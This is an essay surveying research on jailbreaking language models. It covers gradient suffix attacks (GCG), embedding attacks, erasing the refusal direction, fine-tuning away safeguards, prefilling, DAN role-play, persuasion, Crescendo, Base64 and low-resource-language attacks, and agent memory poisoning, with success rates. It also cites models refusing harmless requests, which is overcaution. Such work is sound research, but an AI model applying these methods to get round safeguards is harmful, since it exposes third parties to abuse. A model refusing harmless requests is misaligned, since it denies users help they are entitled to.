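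As a harmless example, suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of France and wants the reply to begin "It is banana". She adds three tokens to the question, which are all exclamation marks at first. The numbers in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | P("It") | P("is") | P("banana") | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
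| ! ! ! | (starting point) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 10.9 |
| peel ! ! | 7.0 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 11.4 |
| ! fruit ! | 8.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 7.9 |
| ! ! yellow | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 9.3 |

The starting loss is −(ln 0.2 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.0001) = 1.6 + 0.1 + 9.2 = 10.9, and nearly all of it comes from "banana". If she went by the gradient alone, she would choose "peel", which raises the loss. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole word is a large change, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. She keeps "fruit" and repeats the process. After some more rounds the three probabilities might be 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.63, and the model then begins with the whole phrase 53% of the time. The loss doesn't reward readable text, so real suffixes usually look like gibberish.

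The search procedure also matters a lot. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses gradients much like GCG does, but it chooses one position at each step and tries swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt got the open-weight chatbot Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests at once and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Some suffixes built on open-weight models also worked on closed ones.

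### An opening is not an answer

In the toy example, the loss covers only the first three tokens of the reply. If the model replied, "It is banana season somewhere, but the capital is Paris," the loss would be very low even though the answer is correct. The model could also reply, "Paris is the usual answer, but the capital is Banana." This is the failure the researcher was looking for, but because the reply opens with the wrong word, its loss may be high and GCG may discard the suffix that produced it.

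In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open-weight model from Google. The model then finished the reply harmlessly. Using a different objective, they also found replies in which a model refused in its first sentences and then answered the request.

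Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, give a better idea of how common the useless replies are. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four open-weight models, labelled the replies by hand, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model, though in different ways. In the paper's main experiments, Gemma 2 refused outright only 4% of the time, but 85% of its replies were incomplete or unfaithful to the request. One model, asked how to plant a bomb, began its reply as the attack intended but then gave gardening advice.

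A better search would not have fixed this. As the loss fell, refusals became rarer, but useless replies became more common and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when Zhu and colleagues wrote the target phrase into the model's reply themselves, which is the best result GCG could achieve, incomplete and unfaithful replies remained frequent.

The way researchers scored attacks made the problem easy to overlook. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the GCG team in counting an attack as a success if the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". An irrelevant reply, such as gardening advice, could therefore count as a success, while a harmful answer that mentioned that the act is illegal would count as a failure.

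Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared a phrase check of this kind with the verdicts of GPT-4o, which read the whole reply. On a small Qwen model, GCG's success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% according to GPT-4o. On a small Llama model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, GPT-4o counted only 4.0% of attempts as successes. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models resist GCG better, but the three models also differ in other ways, including who developed them. They also ran GCG for only 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the original search, so a fuller search might have succeeded more often on the large model.

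### What the search leaves out

Gradient attacks are impractical for long conversations mainly because of the computation required. A researcher who has chosen a target phrase knows all its tokens in advance, so the model can score them in a single pass. To judge a suffix by how a conversation ends, she would have to let the model write every reply, one token at a time. In a forty-message conversation with twenty replies of 200 tokens each, that takes 4,000 passes for one candidate suffix, and about a billion for all the candidates GCG tests in a full run. She would also need a person or another model to write the user's messages.

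The same difficulty arises within a single turn when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) treats aiming GCG at the answer as infeasible, because the answer may come after more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It places the target phrase at the start of the reasoning instead, which moves the target even further from the answer a user would read.

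Persuasive prompts are hard to find by changing one token at a time. A person could get the toy model to name Banana by writing, "In this story, France has moved its capital to a town called Banana." Starting from a row of exclamation marks, GCG would need a dozen or more swaps to write that sentence, and most of the half-finished versions would probably work no better than the exclamation marks. Rando and colleagues list personas, multi-turn conversations and social engineering among the successful attacks that are hard to optimise automatically.

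GCG also leaves the user's own words unchanged, so it can't find attacks that simply reword the request. Zou and colleagues returned to the requests on which their attack had failed with GPT-3.5, and one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, for example changing "Generate instructions" to "Create a tutorial". Nearly all the reworded requests then worked.

An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, can do harm without writing anything harmful in its reply. Mia and colleagues found that a defence could clean up an agent's final answer while its plans, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. A loss that covers the first few words of the answer would miss both this and delayed effects. In MINJA, one of the attacks they tested, the attacker plants text in an agent's memory, and nothing happens until the agent retrieves that text in a later conversation.

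Other failures lie in the software around the model. Suppose a filter checks only the first page of each document, or a program carries out an agent's commands without asking the user. A gradient describes how the model's output changes with its input, and it can't pass through ordinary code like this. A tester who knows nothing about gradients could find the filter's fault by sending it a two-page document.

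Before running a gradient attack, the researcher has to decide what counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues chose abusive language, mainly, they say, because it is fairly easy to check automatically. Choosing a goal for that reason is a streetlight effect, and the team was open about it. Their program searched each reply for words on a list. It counted one reply as a success in which Vicuna swore at the user and immediately added that it was kidding. Rando and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because whether a reply is safe depends on context and judgement that no formal loss function can express. Researchers also cannot write a loss function for a harm that nobody has thought of yet.

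### Changing the objective

Researchers who work on gradient attacks can reply that these are mostly faults of one objective from 2023, which later methods have improved on. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes several of these methods: I-GCG changes the target phrase, DSN also makes refusals less likely, GJO drops some constraints on the form of the reply, and SlotGCG searches for better places to insert the extra tokens. Most of them still add a meaningless string to one message and look at one reply.

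A better target phrase helps a great deal. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 often begins its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target lowered the loss and raised the success rate. Their full method, AdvPrefix, collects possible openings from models whose safety training other people have removed, then picks those that the target model can easily be made to produce and that usually lead to a full answer. When GCG generated a whole 40-token prompt instead of a suffix, the new openings raised its success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%.

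Gradient attacks can produce fluent prompts as well as gibberish. Zhu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to text to guide its search towards fluent prompts. It succeeded on Llama 3 in 5% of cases with the old target phrase and in 78% with the new ones.

The most thorough change is to score the whole answer. Geisler and colleagues let the model write several replies and have another model, the judge, give each one a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is. They then use REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, to work out how to change the prompt:

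direction = sum over replies of (its score − average score of the others) × gradient of log p(reply | x)

Suppose the toy model writes two replies, and the judge gives 0.9 to "Paris is the usual answer, but the capital is Banana" and 0.1 to "Paris". The first reply gets a weight of +0.8 and the second −0.8, so the search changes the prompt to make the first reply more likely and the second less likely, whatever their opening words are. The gradient passes only through the replies' probabilities, so the judge doesn't have to be differentiable and could in principle be a person.

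This objective raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%, with everything else in GCG unchanged. It also raised the rate from 2% to 23% on a version of the model defended with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful.

But if all the sampled replies are harmless, they all score near zero and the formula gives little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore add the old "Sure, here is" phrase to the samples, or a harmful reply from an earlier attack. Using harmful replies from the unprotected model, they reached a 50% success rate against the circuit breakers, though only on requests for which they already had such a reply. The search also covers at most 128 tokens of each reply, so it still can't find a failure that takes forty messages to develop.

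Gradient attacks can target tool use because an agent calls a tool by writing text in a particular format, and a researcher can use that text as the target string. Tan and colleagues list attacks derived from GCG that target systems that look up documents before answering, and others that try to extract private data. Mia and colleagues describe one that makes a model write instructions for a robot. These attacks can show that a model will make a harmful call, but not whether the software receiving the call would have carried it out.

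### Gradients or the objective?

Replacing one part of an attack and keeping the rest can show whether that part is responsible for a blind spot. Geisler and colleagues did this on Llama 3 8B, using 50 harmful requests. They swapped tokens at random instead of using a gradient, then chose among the candidates with their new objective. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Gradient-guided swaps did better than random ones under the same objective, so the gradient was useful, but it mattered less than the choice of objective. The test was small and used only one model, and the random version still needed the probabilities of whole replies, which few closed products reveal.

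Some attacks use no gradients and instead change tokens at random to make "Sure" a more likely opening. A promising opening can mislead them just as it can mislead GCG.

| What GCG misses | Why | Would a search without gradients miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies with a different opening | The loss covers one fixed phrase | Yes, if it aims for the same phrase |
| Rewording and persuasion | It changes single tokens in an added string | Not if it rewrites whole messages |
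| Failures late in a conversation | It scores one reply, and longer tests cost too much | Yes, if it also stops after one reply |
| Faults in the surrounding software | Gradients can't pass through ordinary code | Not if the tester can use the whole product |
| Failures of a model whose weights are secret | There is no gradient to compute | Not necessarily |
| Harms that nobody has named | Someone must define the score first | Yes, if the search is automatic |

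An attacker cannot use gradients only when the model's weights are secret or the fault is in ordinary software, and a suffix built on another model can sometimes get around secret weights. A researcher can give persuasive messages a high score, but a gradient is informative only about small changes, so a search that relies on it has to move in small steps. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search through text as "close to random search". Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Neither criticism applies to images, where small steps are all an attacker needs.

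A streetlight effect that comes from the objective would therefore remain after a switch to other methods. If a team replaced GCG with a language model that writes fluent, persuasive prompts, but still scored it on single replies to the same list of harmful requests, the team would find new ways to get those requests answered and learn nothing about other kinds of harm. A person who talks to a model without a score in mind might notice something nobody had thought to look for.

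## Which failures are visible only to someone with the weights?

Besides searching for a nonsense suffix, someone with a model's weights can feed the model inputs that don't correspond to any text, change its activations while it runs, or train it further to see which abilities come back. These last three techniques are the strongest argument for internal access, because prompting can't reproduce them. Some of them don't need gradients.

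### What an outside tester can miss

In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. If a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests, a tester who sends 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily. A backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a secret phrase, is even harder to find because a tester is very unlikely to hit on the phrase by chance.

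Testers of a closed product also can't tell whether its behavior comes from the model or the filters, which is the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. The distinction matters if a filter later fails, or if someone steals the model and runs it without the filters.

The choice of test inputs can also mislead, since a developer who knows the questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only compare its replies to conservative and liberal users. With the weights, she could check whether the model's activations reveal which group a user belongs to. If they didn't, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't pander. If they did, that wouldn't prove pandering, since a model could represent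 a user's politics without pandering to them.

Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient attacks, and that people devised some of the most effective ones. So the case for giving testers the weights depends less on helping them find better prompts than on letting them do things they can't do with prompts.

### Inputs that nobody can type

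An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a token. GCG is limited to the embeddings of real tokens. Someone who runs the model herself can supply any numbers she likes instead, which makes a language model about as easy to attack as an image classifier.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, added a few such embeddings after a harmful request and repeatedly adjusted them:

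new embedding = old embedding − α × sign of the loss gradient

Here α is the step size. As in GCG, the loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. But this attack changes every number in the added embeddings at once, while GCG swaps one token at a time.

The attack succeeded on every request against all five small models in the main comparison, taking a little over a second on average, while GCG took more than twenty minutes. Two of the five models had circuit breakers, the defence that ordinary GCG rarely beat in Geisler and colleagues' experiment. The 100% success rate is generous, because the researchers checked the output at 20 points during each attack and counted a success if any of the 20 replies was harmful. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

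An outsider can't send these embeddings to a closed model that accepts only text, and the attack stops working if each one is replaced with the nearest real token. However, Schwinn and colleagues used the attack indirectly, to get Llama 2 to write jailbreaks as text. Llama 2 normally refused to do this, but under the embedding attack it complied, and the jailbreaks it wrote had a success rate of 43.6%.

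### Refusal as a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside chat models to see how they refuse. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at many points in the model, and subtracted one average from the other. Each difference gives a direction in the space of activations. They picked the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else, and erased it throughout the model:

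x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is a list of activations and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), then r · x is 4 and x′ is (3, 0), so only the part of x along r is removed.

Erasing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 open-weight chat models tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga, which it described as potentially harmful. An attacker can make the erasure permanent by editing the weights. This requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers, and costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

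On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited version of Qwen 7B complied with 79%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 23% when given its default system prompt and 80% without it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the 80% figure is more realistic.

Refusal probably involves more than the "single direction" of the title. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have different directions and that some components of refusal remain after an erasure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for refusal from one for harmfulness. Under some jailbreaks, a model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful. A tester who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model failed to recognize the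 request as harmful or recognized the harm and answered anyway, and the two faults might need different fixes.

### Safety training that a little more training undoes

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. One method fine-tuned a model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge barely changed, so the safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

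Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two measures to estimate how dangerous a model is in practice:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge test × rate of compliance

If a model scores 85% on the knowledge test and its compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.81. The estimate stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size. After the safeguards were removed, it grew with model size, because larger models know more. A tester who could only prompt the original models would have missed that trend.

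The measure is crude. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of them right by guessing. Fine-tuning also lowered the Llama models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although erasing the refusal direction did not.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and discarded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one of the remaining attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models had defences added by other researchers, some of them designed to resist tampering.

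Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that trains an open-weight model on harmless customer-service records may make the model less safe, and won't know unless it tests it again.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers can also try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. If the model then answers questions about that subject wrongly, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a way to tell which had happened.

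One experiment applied unlearning to facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. It then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened shouldn't teach a model when another did, so if the model recalls the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must have stayed in the weights.

Most of the unlearned facts came back. For knowledge from the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. That figure overstates the share of facts that survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that retained none of the facts would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 31%, but this is far below 88%.

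Schwinn and colleagues found something similar with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of their 55 questions correctly, and the "unlearned" one answered 3.6%. With the embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly, although it had several attempts at each question and the original had one.

The weights were less essential here than those figures suggest. Schwinn and colleagues also asked the unlearned model each question 100 times with more randomness in its word choice, and it answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work that recovered supposedly forgotten information by changing the format of the questions. They also describe a case in which inspecting the model's internals worked less well than prompting. Simple classifiers trained on the activations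 of models unlearned with RMU, a leading method, found little trace of the knowledge, but people could still extract it with handwritten jailbreaks. So prompting is sometimes enough to show that some knowledge remains, and access to the weights is most useful for measuring how much.

### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling is a borderline case because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Someone who wants the answer "banana" can start the model's reply with "It is bana" and let the model finish the word. GCG searches for a suffix that will make a model open with a chosen phrase, but a person running an open-weight model can type that phrase into the reply.

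Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models for *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Nearly all the recent models answered close to 100% of the requests with at least one prefill. Since that test allowed 115 attempts per request, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests, so repeated attempts explain much of its result. Most of the other large recent models gave harmful answers to far fewer requests without prefills.

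A generic opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" worked 19.6% of the time on average, and openings that mentioned the request worked 47.1% of the time. The best kind, which imitated a message from the system running the model, worked 73.7% of the time. A tester who tried only a generic opening would have badly underestimated how often this could work.

### Who can use these weaknesses?

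The answer depends on whether an attacker can run the model herself. In the table, "customer" means someone who can use a closed model only through its developer's interface.

| Weakness | Does the attack use gradients? | Holder of open or stolen weights | Customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs made of raw embeddings | Yes | Can use it | Can't use it |
| Erasing the refusal direction | No | Can use it | Can't use it |
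| Training away the safeguards | Yes | Can use it | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Recovering "unlearned" knowledge | Usually | Can use it | Sometimes, by asking repeatedly or rewording |
| Prefilling | No | Can use it | Only if the interface allows it |

The people at risk are mostly third parties, such as the victims of a scam planned with an altered model. A bank customer who chats with an assistant built on an open-weight model can't attack it with embeddings, because the bank's website accepts only text. Her own risk is that the bank has accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

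Changes to weights can threaten closed models too, although Dombrowski and colleagues state that such changes threaten only open-weight models. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models on the developer's servers, and researchers have used these services to remove safeguards. In one experiment, ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Several companies' interfaces also support prefilling. A developer can withdraw fine-tuning or prefilling once it learns of the problem, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

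Open-weight developers therefore have to build resistance into the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well that works. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams test them, the best defences last only several hundred steps.

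Removing dangerous material from the original training data has worked better, and some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of further training, but an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can still answer questions about a subject it has never seen if the user supplies a textbook.

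Anyone can download these models and test them, so these weaknesses should be well documented. But in their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Developers always have access to their own weights, so lack of access can't explain why they publish so few of these tests.

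### A stress test for closed models?

Testing a model by changing its weights can be worth doing even if the model is closed, accepts only text and offers no fine-tuning, so that no outside attacker could do the same. One reason is that someone could steal the weights. Another is that the tests can provide a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. A model that holds up when testers can change its weights should also hold up against prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

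Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been modified to unlearn hazardous biology. They tried five input attacks on each, including GCG and a handwritten prompt, and six attacks that altered weights or activations. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. It also matched or beat private input attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60 of the 65.

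In one case the difference was large. The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on the biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%. A tester with only the input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Those attacks included GCG, which uses gradients to search for prompts, so using gradients in that way wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

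The same figures show why tampering is a poor measure of what a customer could do. If input attacks gain 2 points and fine-tuning gains 40, fine-tuning gives a safe but very loose upper estimate. Nearly every model fails under fine-tuning, so the result does little to distinguish a closed model that resists prompts from one that doesn't. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that changing the parameters effectively creates a new model instead of probing the old one. Deeb and Roger's method rules out the possibility that retraining taught the model the answers, but it doesn't show that a prompt could have elicited them.

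Milder tampering may be more informative. Che and colleagues found that attacking embeddings and activations, removing some weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text all worked better on models that were more vulnerable to input attacks. Adding tampering results to input-attack results modestly improved predictions of a model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The link was weaker for the government institute's attacks. A separate jailbreaking test covered eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. It found no clear correlation with the standard input attacks, but did find one with a private attack that works over several turns.

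All 65 of these models derive from Llama 3 8B, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. There is good evidence that tampering can show whether a dangerous ability is still in a model, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be for a customer to reach that ability in a large closed model. A developer could measure this by tampering with its own model in private, predicting how well the public version will resist, and letting outsiders test the prediction with prompts.

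## Which weaknesses were found by prompting alone?

ChatGPT's users started looking for ways round its safety training soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. They had no access to the weights, and most of them weren't researchers. They wrote inputs, read the outputs and told each other what worked. These users and the researchers who adopted their methods found several broad classes of weakness. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to talk about bananas.

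### Role-play and persuasion

In a role-play attack, the user asks the chatbot to play a character who doesn't follow the chatbot's rules. The most famous is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

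The five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the collected prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate on this version rose from 48% to 86%.

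A user can also try to persuade the chatbot without asking it to play a role. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*) took 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeals and endorsements by authorities, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each one. On each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at least 92% of the 50 requests had a rewritten version that worked. Each request could take up to 400 attempts, so the figure shows that some persuasive wording works for nearly every request, not that persuasion usually works. In a shorter test on two Claude models, none of the rewritten requests succeeded.

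*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of persuasion better by pairing every persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacked the persuasive element. In one pair, the person asking how to make a regulated drug was either Marie Curie or a stranger standing near her. Across 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before they answer, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to grant an easier request first. The researchers chose drugs that the models only sometimes refused to discuss, so the effect could be smaller for requests that models almost always refuse.

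### Long conversations and long prompts

Gradual escalation also starts by getting the model to agree to something small. A user could ask the chatbot that avoids discussing bananas about tropical farming, then about the main export crops, and then about how people eat the third crop on its list. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The Microsoft researchers first tried it by hand on seven models, using ten forbidden tasks and at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although in two of those a separate filter reacted to the output. They then automated the attack by having a language model write the user's messages.

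In a Crescendo attack, none of the user's messages needs to contain anything harmful, so a filter that reads only those messages has little to catch. Defences that work against single-message attacks can fail too. Circuit breakers had reduced the success rate of various single-message attacks on a Llama model to an average of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the same model succeeded. Each of these attacks could take up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, so part of the gap may come from the extra effort. The study then examined the model's internal representations to find out why the attacks worked, so in this case researchers found the weakness by prompting and used white-box access to investigate it.

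An attacker can also fill a single long prompt with examples. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant discusses bananas make another answer about bananas more likely. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried a prompt with only a few examples, which worked on 53% of 32 harmful requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described a much longer version, many-shot jailbreaking, which uses more than 100 examples according to Russinovich and colleagues.

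### Encodings and less-used languages

A chatbot that refuses a question in English may answer it in Morse code. The computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed this out about GPT-4 on Twitter in 2023. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and Claude answered 38%.

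Ordinary languages can have the same effect. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The test included four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. An attacker who could try all four would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages.

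The 79% success rate is not typical of any one language. In Guarani it was 16%, and about two-thirds of the replies were unclear, often because GPT-4 had only identified the language or translated the request. Still, the attack required no skill, and Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters.

### Two causes

Wei and colleagues wanted to know why such different attacks work, and proposed two causes.

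The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a user tells the banana-averse chatbot to begin its answer with "What a fun question!" Its training rewards it for following harmless instructions like this. After that opening, its training to predict text makes a refusal unlikely, because people rarely refuse a request right after saying something like that.

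The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A large model learns from an enormous range of text, including Morse code and Base64, but it learns to refuse from far fewer examples, and probably none of them are encoded. It can therefore understand an encoded question without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them, then removing or reversing the element that was supposed to make each attack work. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

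| What the prompt did | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made the request with no attack | 3% | 0% |
| Asked for an eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Asked for the opening "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Ruled out apologies and other common parts of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Reversed those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Used Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Used Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
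| Used Base64 for the reply only | 6% | 3% |

The comparisons are mostly consistent with the two causes, but the numbers are small. On GPT-4, for example, the eager opening worked on seven requests and "Hello!" worked on two. Combining several attacks gave much clearer results. One combination worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

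The results for Claude also showed the limits of fixing one attack at a time. Claude resisted nearly all the role-play prompts that worked on GPT-4, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request in that form. Other attacks still succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, partly because they can read encodings that smaller ones can't.

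Other researchers have used the two causes to explain attacks that Wei and colleagues didn't test. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) applies both causes to long conversations, where a model tries to be helpful by following instructions across several turns, but its safety training contains few such conversations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account "a prominent hypothesis" and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

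### Could gradients have led to the same account?

Gradient researchers had already come close to the idea of competing objectives. GCG, published in the same month as Wei and colleagues' paper, relies on much the same effect as the eager opening. But the researchers supplied that idea themselves when they chose the target phrase, and the gibberish the search returned does little to explain why it works.

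Gradient search would have been much less likely to lead researchers to mismatched generalisation. GCG leaves the user's request in plain English, where safety training is strongest. It searches token by token, and half of a Base64 message would be no more useful to that search than any other nonsense. Even if a prompt made the model answer in Base64, the loss would score that answer as a failure.

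Wei and colleagues didn't reach their account by prompting alone either. They started from what developers had published about safety training, including the formula OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The formula rewards the model both for giving answers people prefer and for staying close to its original behaviour, and these goals can conflict. Casper and colleagues call this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, and it helped more than gradients would have.

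Access to the weights would be more useful for testing Wei and colleagues' account. They could confirm their proposed causes only indirectly because GPT-4 and Claude are closed, and they called for open copies of safety-trained models that researchers could study in detail. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A researcher could use such directions in an open-weight model to check whether it still represents a request as harmful while complying with it. If it does, competing objectives would be a plausible explanation. If the model's activations don't represent an encoded request as harmful, that would point to mismatched generalisation.

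Black-box data can also support more detailed explanations. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests, sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, and labelled 37 readable features of the prompts. It identified two features as direct causes of jailbreaks: giving the model an admirable character to play and dividing the task into more steps. But with 37 features and only 100 templates, the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate.

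### Faults in the whole product

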